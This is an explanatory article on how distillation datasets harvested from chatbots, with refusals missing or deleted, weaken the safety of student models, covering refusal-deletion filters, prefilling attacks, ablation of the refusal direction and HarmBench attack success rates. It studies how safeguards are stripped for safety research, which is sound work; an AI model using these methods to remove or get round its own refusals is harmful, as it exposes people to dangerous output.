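# How sparse refusals in harvested training data shape the safety of distilled language models

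## What a harvested dataset is and why it contains few refusals

Knowledge distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are well suited to it because anyone with an account can collect the text they produce. A small student can learn a good part of a large teacher's skill in mathematics or programming from a file of worked answers.

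Chatbot developers also train their models to refuse. A refusal is an answer that declines all or part of a request because complying could cause harm. Collections of teacher answers often contain few refusals. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that distillation can copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. Experiments and model releases since 2023 can help show how often this happens and how much of it is due to missing refusals.

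A harvested dataset for distillation is a list of prompts, each paired with a teacher model's answer. Developers collect the pairs through the teacher's API, the interface programs use to send it requests, or from conversations that users have shared.

### From prompts to a trained student

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than a thousand experiments on making such datasets, so their pipeline is a good example. They chose prompts from 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science, including forum posts, competition problems and questions written by another model. They sent the prompts to a teacher, at first DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and kept both the reasoning trace and the final answer. A batch of 31,600 examples cost about $300. They tried filtering out answers that a checking model rejected or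 that disagreed with most of the teacher's other attempts, but no filter helped much. Finally, they trained a student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the result. This is an instruct model, meaning that its developer had already trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The finished dataset has 1.2 million examples from a different teacher, QwQ-32B, which scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on the target benchmarks but produced better students.

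The training step goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Write *x* for a prompt, *y* for the teacher's answer, *D* for the dataset and θ for the student's adjustable parameters. Training changes θ so as to make this sum small:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\right)$$

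The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69. The formula scores refusals and harmful answers in the same way as any other string of tokens, and a prompt missing from *D* adds nothing. Wang (2026) makes the general point in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that distillation constrains a student only on the signals and inputs that the developer sampled.

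The formula describes response-based distillation, which needs only the teacher's text. Logit-based distillation also needs the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, and the student learns to match all of these probabilities. Suppose a teacher faces a prompt near the line between harmless and harmful, and gives a 70% probability to a first word that opens an answer and 30% to one that opens a refusal. A response-based student sees only the word the teacher produced, while a logit-based student sees both probabilities and so learns something about refusing even from a prompt that the teacher answered. A closed API normally returns only text, so harvesting from one is response-based.

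The technique is much the same whether or not the teacher's owner agrees to it. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under a permissive licence. Many firms do this openly. Black Forest Labs distilled its own image generator into smaller versions, and OpenAI offers customers tools for distilling its models, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. The Forum uses "adversarial" for distillation that typically involves covert access and often breaches the provider's terms. CNAS, which has in mind the harvesting campaigns that American developers reported, reserves the word for unauthorised extraction that benefits a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction, so its definition would exclude an American hobbyist who broke the same terms.

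Permission to harvest a model's outputs has little effect on how many refusals the dataset contains, though. QwQ-32B has an open licence, but the dataset that Guha and colleagues built with it contains no safety data.

### Prompt selection and refusal deletion

That dataset is a clear case of prompt selection, where refusals are rare because few harmful prompts reached the teacher. A request to solve an integral, for example, gives a model no reason to refuse. Choosing prompts to improve scores can narrow the range further. Guha and colleagues found that students did better when the questions came from the one or two best sources than when they came from a wide mix.

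Even with the same teacher, the choice of prompts can greatly change the share of refusals. By the labels in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023), ChatGPT complied with 93% of sincere questions from Quora and 53% of insincere ones. A collector who used only the sincere questions would have gathered about a seventh as many refusals per thousand prompts as one who used only the insincere ones.

In refusal deletion, the collector removes the teacher's refusals from the dataset. WizardLM, an early open chatbot, was trained on 70,000 answers from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Another developer then released an "uncensored" version, trained without the answers that seemed to moralise, so that others could add their own alignment later. In May 2023, Willison compared the two training datasets in *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils* and found that 15,026 rows, a little over a fifth, had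 been removed. That share is not a refusal rate, because the cleaning script dropped every answer that contained any of a long list of phrases, including common apologies. It also dropped a reply in which the model only asked for the text it was supposed to analyse. In *OpenHermes-7B*, teknium describes similar cleaning of a dataset that ended up with 242,000 entries, most of them written by GPT-4.

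Deleting refusals also skews the examples that remain. Chatbots choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer another. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how users react to refusals, describes a request for a fan-fiction cartoon episode involving hypnosis that appears word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4-Turbo. The model refused nine times and complied once. If a collector deletes the refusals, only the compliant answer remains, and the teacher appears to always comply with this request. Under prompt selection, the request would be absent from the dataset.

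Filters for correctness remove some refusals unintentionally. For an earlier set of 114,000 questions, the OpenThoughts team checked mathematical answers against known solutions, ran tests on code, and discarded reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer. Refusals and honest "I don't know" answers fail such checks.

Other refusals never become text. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the refusals that a model writes from the blocks that a provider's separate classifier imposes before or during generation. On harmless prompts that look harmful, the classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model wrote refusals to a further 6.2%. A harvester would have collected complete refusals only from that 6.2%.

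### Published counts of refusals

The number of refusals counted in a dataset depends on the definition of refusal. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) separates "should not" refusals, which concern matters such as harm, law and privacy, from "cannot" refusals, in which the model lacks the information, skill or means (a text model cannot draw). Only the first kind is a refusal in the sense that matters for safety, but published counts often mix the two.

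The best figures on refusals cover two large chat logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a public demonstration site where visitors in 2023 could choose among many models, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users posted themselves, was a common source of training data in 2023. There are no known figures for the share of refusals in ShareGPT or in the open sets of reasoning traces.

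| Dataset | Teacher | Refusals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | GPT-4 | 8.0% of answers | Kireyev |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.1% of answers | Kireyev |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Llama-2-13b-chat | 21.8% of answers | Kireyev |
| WildChat, general traffic | GPT-4.1-mini | 1.9% of answers | Kireyev |
| WildChat, general traffic | GPT-4o | 4.2% of answers | Kireyev |
| WildChat, general traffic | GPT-4o-mini | 5.7% of answers | Kireyev |
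| ShareGPT | ChatGPT | share unknown; a search gathered 884 examples | von Recum and colleagues |
| OpenThoughts3 | QwQ-32B | no count known | – |

The percentages probably overstate safety refusals. They cover only English conversations, and the language model that labelled the answers also counted "cannot" answers. The labelling model flagged 11.8% of answers from the original Llama-13b, a base model with no training to follow instructions or refuse. That is a higher share than it flagged for GPT-4, so the label must include many answers that are not trained refusals.

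The refusal share also depends on which prompts users send. When Kireyev sampled only WildChat conversations whose opening message had a raised moderation score, GPT-4.1-mini's refusal share rose from 1.9% to 14.1%, although GPT-4o-mini's barely changed. The ordinary public release of WildChat leaves out flagged conversations, so the prompts have already been filtered before a developer downloads them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an idea of how many refusals a new harvest from such prompts would contain. In its test, three open-weight models refused 2.3%, 2.7% and 4.3% of 100,000 such prompts.

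Even if a log keeps its refusals, it may also contain the refused material in the model's next reply. Kireyev classed 58% of the non-empty messages users sent after a refusal as retries of the same request and another 20% as jailbreak attempts, which are worded to trick a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse.

The kinds of refusals in a dataset matter as well as the number. von Recum and colleagues gathered thousands of refusals from six public datasets, and none concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. A student model trained on those refusals would see no examples from the area where many developers are strictest.

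Cleaned harvested datasets therefore contain few refusals, and reasoning-trace datasets almost certainly do too. "Few" is a much less accurate description of raw chat logs from 2023, where a tenth of a teacher's answers might count as refusals.

### Measuring harm, over-refusal and abstention

Tests of a student model's safety usually start from a list of harmful prompts. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of those prompts that get a harmful answer. HarmBench is a widely used list, and the version that Guha and colleagues ran has 400 prompts on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. They used GPT-4o to grade the answers and counted only those with the top score of 5 as harmful. A team that also counted a 4 would report a higher ASR for the same model, so rates from different papers are often not comparable.

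A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero but be useless, so the second measure is over-refusal. This is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, often because they resemble harmful ones. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. OR-Bench also tests for over-refusal, and the Claude Opus 5 figures above come from its hard subset.

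Abstention tests measure whether a model declines questions it cannot answer and answers the rest. Examples of the first kind include questions about events after its training data ended or outcomes nobody can yet foresee, and requests to fix a program that the user forgot to paste in. Calibration, a related measure, is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Wang argues that each of these needs its own test, because a student can match its teacher's main benchmark score and still differ from it on any of them.

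All of these measures classify each answer as either compliance or refusal, though some answers fall in between. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* examined more than 2,000 ChatGPT replies and concluded that there is no sharp line between the two. The Beam paper separately counts answers in which a model pivots or asks for clarification.

The plain refusal rate, the share of all prompts that a model declines, is the easiest figure to collect and the least informative. Suppose two hypothetical models, A and B, receive the same 1,000 prompts: 30 harmful, 70 harmless but worded like the harmful ones, and 900 clearly harmless. Each model refuses 30 prompts and gives a harmful answer to every harmful prompt it doesn't refuse.

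| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (of 30) | 27 | 3 |
| Harmless look-alikes refused (of 70) | 3 | 27 |
| Refusal rate, all prompts | 3% | 3% |
| ASR | 10% | 90% |
| Over-refusal on look-alikes | 4% | 39% |

Model A's refusals are well judged. Model B complies with nearly all harmful requests and refuses more than a third of innocent requests that use alarming words. If further training cut either model's refusal rate to 1%, the model could become better or much worse, depending on which 20 refusals were removed.

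## How missing refusals can change a student, with a worked calculation

Refusal deletion and prompt selection should affect a student differently. A short calculation gives the expected effect of deletion. There is no equally simple calculation for selection, whose effect depends on what the student knew before and how far the new training generalizes, but research on how models represent refusal gives some idea of what to expect.

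### What deletion does to a refusal rate

Suppose a teacher refuses prompt *x* with probability *r*(*x*). A collector gathers many answers to it, keeps each refusal with probability $s_r$, and keeps each compliant answer with probability $s_c$. The share of refusals among the kept answers is then

$$\tilde r(x)=\frac{r(x)\,s_r}{r(x)\,s_r+\left(1-r(x)\right)s_c}$$

The pattern is easier to see in odds, meaning refusals divided by compliant answers. A 90% refusal rate is odds of 9 to 1. Deletion multiplies the odds by $s_r/s_c$, whatever the prompt. Write logit *p* for the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), and the multiplication becomes an addition:

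$$\operatorname{logit}\tilde r(x)=\operatorname{logit} r(x)+\ln\frac{s_r}{s_c}$$

The SFT loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the shares in its data. A student that fitted the kept answers perfectly would therefore refuse at the rate $\tilde r(x)$ instead of the teacher's *r*(*x*).

If a filter misses one refusal in twenty and keeps every compliant answer, then $s_r$ = 0.05, $s_c$ = 1, and the shift is ln 0.05, or about −3.0. The table starts from 1,000 answers to each of five prompts.

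| Teacher's refusal rate | Refusals kept | Compliant answers kept | Refusal rate in kept data | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 50 | 1 | 98% | 2 |
| 99% | 50 | 10 | 83% | 16 |
| 90% | 45 | 100 | 31% | 59 |
| 50% | 25 | 500 | 5% | 45 |
| 10% | 5 | 900 | 0.6% | 9 |

Refusal rates fall most for borderline prompts, particularly those that the teacher usually but not always refuses. The largest drop is from 82% to 18%. The fan-fiction request that GPT-4-Turbo refused nine times out of ten is close to this worst case.

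The point at which refusal and compliance are equally likely also moves, from *r*(*x*) = 50% for the teacher to *r*(*x*) = 95% in the kept data. This matters a great deal if a developer runs the student with no randomness, so that it always gives its most likely answer. If we treat refusal as a single choice, the student would then comply every time with a request that its teacher refuses 94% of the time.

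The refusal rates in the table make flagrantly harmful prompts look safer than they are. When refusals fall from 99% to 83%, compliance rises from 1% to 17%. Someone who sent such a request ten times would have about a 10% chance of getting at least one compliant answer from the teacher and an 84% chance of getting one from the student.

The same effect reduces over-refusals. If the teacher wrongly refuses a harmless prompt a tenth of the time, the student would almost never refuse it, which is roughly what the people who clean these datasets want.

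If the filter catches every refusal, $s_r$ is zero and the formula no longer works. Only compliant answers remain, so any prompt that the teacher always refuses disappears from the data. For those prompts, deleting every refusal amounts to prompt selection.

### The statistical source of the formula, and its limits

*Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) discusses this shift for rare outcomes such as wars. One example has 303,814 yearly pairings of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. A researcher can save a lot of work by keeping every war and a small random share of the peaceful pairs. A collector who deletes refusals also selects data by outcome, but keeps the common outcome and discards most of the rare one.

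Logistic regression models the log-odds of an outcome as a constant plus a weighted sum of explanatory variables. Selecting by outcome biases only the constant. If τ is the true share of the outcome and $\bar y$ is its share in the selected sample, King and Zeng give the bias as

$$\ln\left[\left(\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\right)\left(\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right)\right]$$

The odds in the selected sample are $s_r/s_c$ times the true odds, so this reduces to ln($s_r/s_c$), the same shift as before. The estimated weights on the explanatory variables are still correct in a large sample. By analogy, a student trained on a partly cleaned dataset could still learn which requests are worse than others but set the wrong threshold for refusing them.

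That result holds only if some examples of each outcome survive cleaning and if, among cases with the same outcome, selection does not depend on the explanatory variables. Real cleaning often breaks these conditions. King and Zeng illustrate the problem with a comparison between liver cancer patients at a hospital and a random sample of people without the disease. The patients also differ from the sample in how readily they seek medical care.

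A phrase filter has a similar fault. The script that cleaned WizardLM's data matched wording, so it would catch a stock apology but could miss a refusal that changed the subject. If a teacher apologized when refusing questions about weapons but changed the subject when asked about self-harm, $s_r$ would differ between the two topics, and so would the shift. The student would then get the ranking of requests wrong as well as the threshold. The script also deleted some compliant answers, so $s_c$ was below 1 for some prompts.

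King and Zeng extend their result to neural networks with a single logistic output, in which only one constant in the final layer needs correcting. A language model has no such constant, because it chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step and the parameters that make a refusal likely also affect its other outputs. Most harvested prompts appear only once, so a student has to learn from similar prompts. Training is often short, so the student probably ends up somewhere between its old behaviour and the behaviour in the kept data.

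A bias against rare outcomes could also make a student depart from the formula. King and Zeng found that ordinary logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare outcomes even in unselected data, and that a large sample doesn't fix this if the outcome is rare enough. If SFT has a similar bias, a student would refuse even less than its data imply. The formula is therefore a better guide to the pattern of losses across prompts than to exact percentages.

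### Prompts that the collector never sent

If the collector selects which prompts to send but keeps every answer, $s_r$ equals $s_c$ and the shift is zero. The dataset then shows the teacher's true refusal rate on those prompts but contains no information about any others.

How a student responds to a harmful request depends heavily on its starting point. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested base and instruct versions of two models on 330 harmful instructions. The base version of Llama-2-7B had an ASR of 68.6% and the instruct version 0%. For Gemma-7B the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%. An instruct student could lose nearly all of its refusal behavior, whereas a base student has very little to lose.

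Instruct models vary widely, however, in how readily they comply with harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of the answers that developers use for safety training, found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the requests in a harmful benchmark. A student built on that model would look unsafe after distillation even if the training had changed nothing, so any experiment on an instruct student needs to measure its compliance before training too.

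The effect of missing refusals on an instruct student depends on whether training on harmless prompts changes its answers to harmful ones. Two findings from 2024 about how models store refusal suggest it might.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues argued that safety training mostly changes the opening of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to their harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the base models, which had no safety training, to start each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the attack success rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that harmful instructions rarely follow such an apology.

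To see where the safety training had acted, they gave the base and instruct models the same harmful answers and compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to each next token. The models differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that, so there was little to prevent harmful output once the instruct model got past its usual opening. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful output 42.1% of the time when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied the first forty.

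Refusals are fragile under further training because they begin in the first tokens of a response, where SFT can push hardest. In a standard language model, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave that token. A token with a probability of 0.1% gets a push of 0.999, and one with a probability of 90% gets a push of 0.1. An instruct model is often likely to open with a pleasantry such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training data may go straight to the answer. The student then gives the first tokens in the data a low probability, so they get very large pushes.

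Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless datasets, one of database queries and one of dialogue summaries. After ten steps, the ASR had risen from 1.5% to 13.6% and 22.1% respectively. After more than 600 steps, it was only slightly higher, at 14.9% and 25.5%. They hypothesized that the mismatch in openings explains the rise, and the timing fits that well.

However, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps cut the final ASR from 23.4% to 3.8% on the summaries and from 15.4% to 3.3% on the queries. When Gemma-1.1-7B-IT was trained on the same summaries, its ASR rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%. The team used a learning rate four times lower for Gemma, so the settings may explain its resilience as much as the model does.

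Recent work on mathematics supports the idea that training data can change how an answer opens while leaving the rest of the skill in place. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, split the probability of an answer *y* into two parts, where *c* is its opening:

$$p(c,y\mid x)=p(c\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,c)$$

The researchers retrained Olmo-3-7B from an intermediate checkpoint after replacing the word "okay" throughout the data. The chance that it would open a solution with "Okay" after a line break fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. Yet when they supplied that opening, the model still reasoned through the problem. If refusals work in the same way, a student could almost stop opening with "I cannot" and still be able to finish a refusal that begins that way. The same study found that a base model's mix of refusal and compliance varies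 with the opening.

Later research has qualified the view that safety training is shallow, finding that its depth depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged curriculum with standard preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The curriculum suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total, and its advantage held well past the opening of the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signals of harm persist in models as a harmful answer gets longer. The signals were clearest when the researchers interrupted the text with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

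Deeper training also seems to survive harmless SFT better. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on extra examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. After further training on the dialogue summaries, this version had an ASR of 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model after the same training. In models that write out their reasoning, the decision to refuse may come before the answer begins, in the first sentence of the reasoning trace.

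### The refusal direction

The other finding concerns a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. Researchers can average these lists over a set of harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. Call it *v*, scaled to length 1, and let *h* be the activations at some point in the text. Two simple interventions are

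$$h' = h + \alpha v \qquad\text{and}\qquad h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

The first adds an amount α of the direction, and the second removes it entirely. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing this one direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests and that adding it made models refuse harmless ones, as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more than one direction controls refusal, with families of directions spanning up to five dimensions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for eleven sets of prompts, among them hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information. Typical cosine similarities between these directions were 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same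 direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Removing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on prompts that called for a refusal for other reasons. A student could therefore lose its safety refusals and still decline some questions it cannot answer.

The single direction still describes the effects of interventions well. Joad and colleagues found that adding any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. In the eight models that *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested, a half dose of a model's own refusal direction changed refusal less than a full dose, while random directions of the same size had almost no effect.

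This knob is a language model's closest equivalent to the constant in King and Zeng's regression. Turning it down makes the model less likely to refuse requests of any kind, but doesn't necessarily affect its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Minionese* also describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. After a successful jailbreak, a model could still represent a request internally as harmful while complying with it.

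### How harmless training could reach harmful prompts

Both findings suggest the same mechanism. Training on a harvested dataset of compliant answers reinforces opening with an answer thousands of times. The student could fit this data by learning something narrow about mathematics questions, or by becoming generally more inclined to start answering, through a change in its usual openings or a small shift away from the refusal direction. The loss function doesn't favor the narrow change, because the dataset has no harmful prompts on which the general change would increase the loss. Including a few refusals in the data would penalize the general change.

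There is also strong reason to expect little damage. An instruct student already complies with harmless requests, so training on them gives it no refusals to unlearn. Most of the training signal comes from differences in style and content, which may have almost no effect on refusals. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, trained control students on harmless answers from an unaltered copy of the same model. On 100 test prompts, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 2% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 4% to 6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a difference of one and two answers respectively.

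Those students trained on text in their own style, which should change a model about as little as any training can. A harvested dataset usually comes from a different, stronger model, whose answers may open with words to which the student assigns low probability. Researchers have directly measured how far ordinary harmless data moves the refusal direction.

### Three predictions

A student trained on data with the refusals filtered out should refuse less often than its teacher on every kind of prompt, with the largest drop on borderline ones. It should also refuse fewer harmless requests. If the filter missed some refusals, the student's refusal rate should fall least on requests that the teacher almost always refused. Equal drops on borderline and flagrant requests would be evidence against the formula.

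Training a base student on data shaped by prompt selection should produce a model that complies with most harmful requests, because neither its earlier training nor the harvested data did much to train it to refuse. A strict teacher and a lax one should therefore yield students with similar ASRs, provided the prompts were the same and neither teacher had reason to refuse them.

An instruct student trained under prompt selection should keep most of the refusals it started with. Its refusal rate before training should predict its final rate better than the teacher's rate does. Any loss should occur mostly in the first training steps and be larger when the learning rate is high or the teacher's answers begin very differently from the student's.

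## Chatbots trained on ChatGPT output in 2023, with refusals absent, kept or deleted

Developers built the first wave of distilled chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Meta had given researchers access to its LLaMA base models, and small teams found that brief training on text from OpenAI's models turned LLaMA into a passable chatbot. These chatbots are far less capable than current distilled models and are now mostly of historical interest. However, it is easier to tell where their refusals came from, because they started from base models with no safety training, while many current distilled models start from instruct models.

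The chatbots' training datasets also differed in whether they contained refusals. Alpaca's prompts included almost nothing that the teacher model would refuse. Vicuna's developers used ChatGPT conversations that still contained refusals. Developers of "uncensored" chatbots deleted refusals, and Zephyr's developers deleted disclaimers that resemble refusals.

### Alpaca and its harmless prompts

Stanford's Alpaca team had an OpenAI model expand an existing set of 175 human-written tasks into 52,000 instructions with answers. Most were everyday writing and question-answering tasks, so this was an almost pure case of prompt selection. For *Lion*, Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2023) reused these prompts and took the selection further. They had ChatGPT score its own answers and the student's for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, then write more prompts like those on which the student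 trailed by at least a point. The prompts it marked as hard tended to involve mathematics and programming. If the student complied with a harmful request that ChatGPT had refused, it might well get the higher score, and the loop would then skip a prompt on which the student needed correcting.

The best evidence on how Alpaca's data affected safety comes from Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They trained LLaMA 7B on 20,000 examples from a cleaned copy of the Alpaca dataset and gave it malicious instructions, such as a request for ways to make money while breaking the law. They read the first 50 answers and judged 44 unsafe. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 95%, but even at 76% the student would have complied with most harmful requests, as one would expect of a base model fine-tuned only on harmless prompts.

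Alpaca's data may have made LLaMA somewhat less safe. Qi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 68.6% for the base version of Llama-2-7B, a closely related model, although they used different prompts and a different judge. Bianchi and colleagues argue that the better a model gets at following instructions, the easier it becomes to extract harmful content from it, unless safety is part of the training.

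The student could still recognise hateful claims, but it had not learned to decline requests to defend them. When the researchers asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, it tended to disagree, yet it wrote an argument for the same claim when they told it to. This fits the finding that models represent harm and refusal separately.

### ChatGPT's refusals in shared conversations

Vicuna's developers trained LLaMA on conversations from ShareGPT, in which real users had asked ChatGPT for all sorts of things, including some it refused. Bianchi and colleagues observed that models trained on ShareGPT inherited some of ChatGPT's guardrails, and that Vicuna would refuse to explain how to kill someone.

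Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues studied this kind of dataset more systematically in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They then trained three base models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion), on amounts of this data ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

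The students impressed people at first. Crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Tests of factual knowledge gave a very different result. Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions that people typed into Google, produced these scores:

| Model | Before training | After broad ChatGPT data | After 6,000 similar factual questions |
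|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | – | – |

Some of the fall after broad training may reflect a change in format, because the benchmark expects short answers and the students had learned to chat. The broad data clearly gave them none of ChatGPT's extra knowledge, but they did pick up its style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the student trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of the untrained model's answers to be authoritative in tone, compared with 99% of the answers from a student trained on only 20 million tokens.

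Student models seem to learn ChatGPT's habit of refusing along with its style. Gudibande and colleagues gave their students the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts, which can lead a model into offensive text, and scored the results with an automatic toxicity detector. The students were less toxic than the base models, and training on more ChatGPT data reduced their toxicity further. The team attributed this to the students learning to abstain as ChatGPT does.

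This is decent evidence that some of a teacher's caution transfers when its refusals stay in the data, but weaker evidence that the refusals themselves are responsible. A student that had only learned to sound like a polite assistant would also write less offensive text, and the researchers did not train a student on the same conversations with the refusals removed. Toxicity is also a poor measure of harmful help, because a clear, courteous guide to fraud would get a low toxicity score.

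### Uncensored chatbots and Zephyr

The hobbyists who made uncensored chatbots came close to testing how deleting refusals affects safety, but they didn't measure the results. One of them deleted refusals from WizardLM's data, and others cleaned ShareGPT in a similar way. Neither Bianchi and colleagues nor HarmBench compared an uncensored model with its original, so we can learn more from these releases about how people deleted refusals than about what effect it had.

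Zephyr, a chatbot from the AI company Hugging Face, is better documented. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*Zephyr*, 2023) first trained Mistral 7B, a base model, on all of UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5-turbo. The resulting chatbot tended to open its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. The team then corrected the capitalisation in the data, filtered it for helpfulness and removed unwanted answers, leaving about 200,000 dialogues.

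A disclaimer about personal experience is closer to a "cannot" answer than to a safety refusal. But the model card for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta* describes the cleaning more broadly. According to the card, removing the datasets' "in-built alignment" raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, and made the model more helpful, but also made it likely to write problematic text on request. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to delete refusals, because their chatbot then scores better on a popular benchmark.

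Zephyr also combines deletion with prompt selection. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote both sides of the UltraChat dialogues, on topics set by the dataset's creators, so the data probably contained few harmful requests even before filtering. The filter may have removed many disclaimers but few refusals. Tunstall and colleagues say that they did not consider safety, and that distilling it would be harder because that kind of synthetic data takes more work to curate.

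Zephyr then went through a second stage, known as direct preference optimisation or DPO. Four models answered each of 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 scored the answers on criteria such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, $y_w$, and one of the other three, chosen at random, became the rejected one, $y_l$. Write $p_0$ for the model after the first stage and σ for the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For each pair, training makes this loss small:

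$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss falls when the model makes the preferred answer more likely, or the rejected one less likely, than it was after the first stage. The constant β, which was 0.1 for Zephyr, controls how far the model can move from its first-stage state. If one of the four models refused a prompt and another complied and got the top score, the refusal had a one in three chance of becoming the rejected answer, in which case the loss pushed Zephyr away from it. DPO can therefore penalise refusals, whereas SFT on cleaned data only fails to reward them.

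### Attack success rates for Vicuna and Zephyr

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested Vicuna, Zephyr and their relatives on the same prompts, with no randomness in the models' output. Its standard set has 200 self-contained harmful requests. Another 100 requests come with supporting text, such as a person's details for a targeted email. A trained classifier counted an answer as harmful if the model clearly tried to fulfil the request, even badly, so that weak models would not look safe because of incompetence.

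| Model | Starting model | ASR, plain requests | ASR, requests with context | ASR, human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | – | 16.5% | 43% | 25.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | – | 35.0% | 62% | 2.7% |
| Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | 21.5% | 52% | 47.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 13B | 13.5% | 43% | 46.9% |
| Orca 2 7B | Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 71% | 51.9% |
| Orca 2 13B | Llama 2 13B | 44.0% | 83% | 54.1% |
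| Zephyr 7B | Mistral 7B | 83.0% | 86% | 83.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Mistral 7B | 46.0% | 86% | 71.1% |

On plain requests, Vicuna behaved much like its teacher. The June version of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 33 harmful answers out of 200, Vicuna 13B gave 27 and Vicuna 7B gave 43. These differences could be due to chance, and they are smaller than the difference between the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Neither version is exactly the model whose conversations people were posting in early 2023. Zephyr gave 166 harmful answers, a rate close to that of LLaMA trained on Alpaca and to the 85.4% that Qi and colleagues measured for a base Gemma model.

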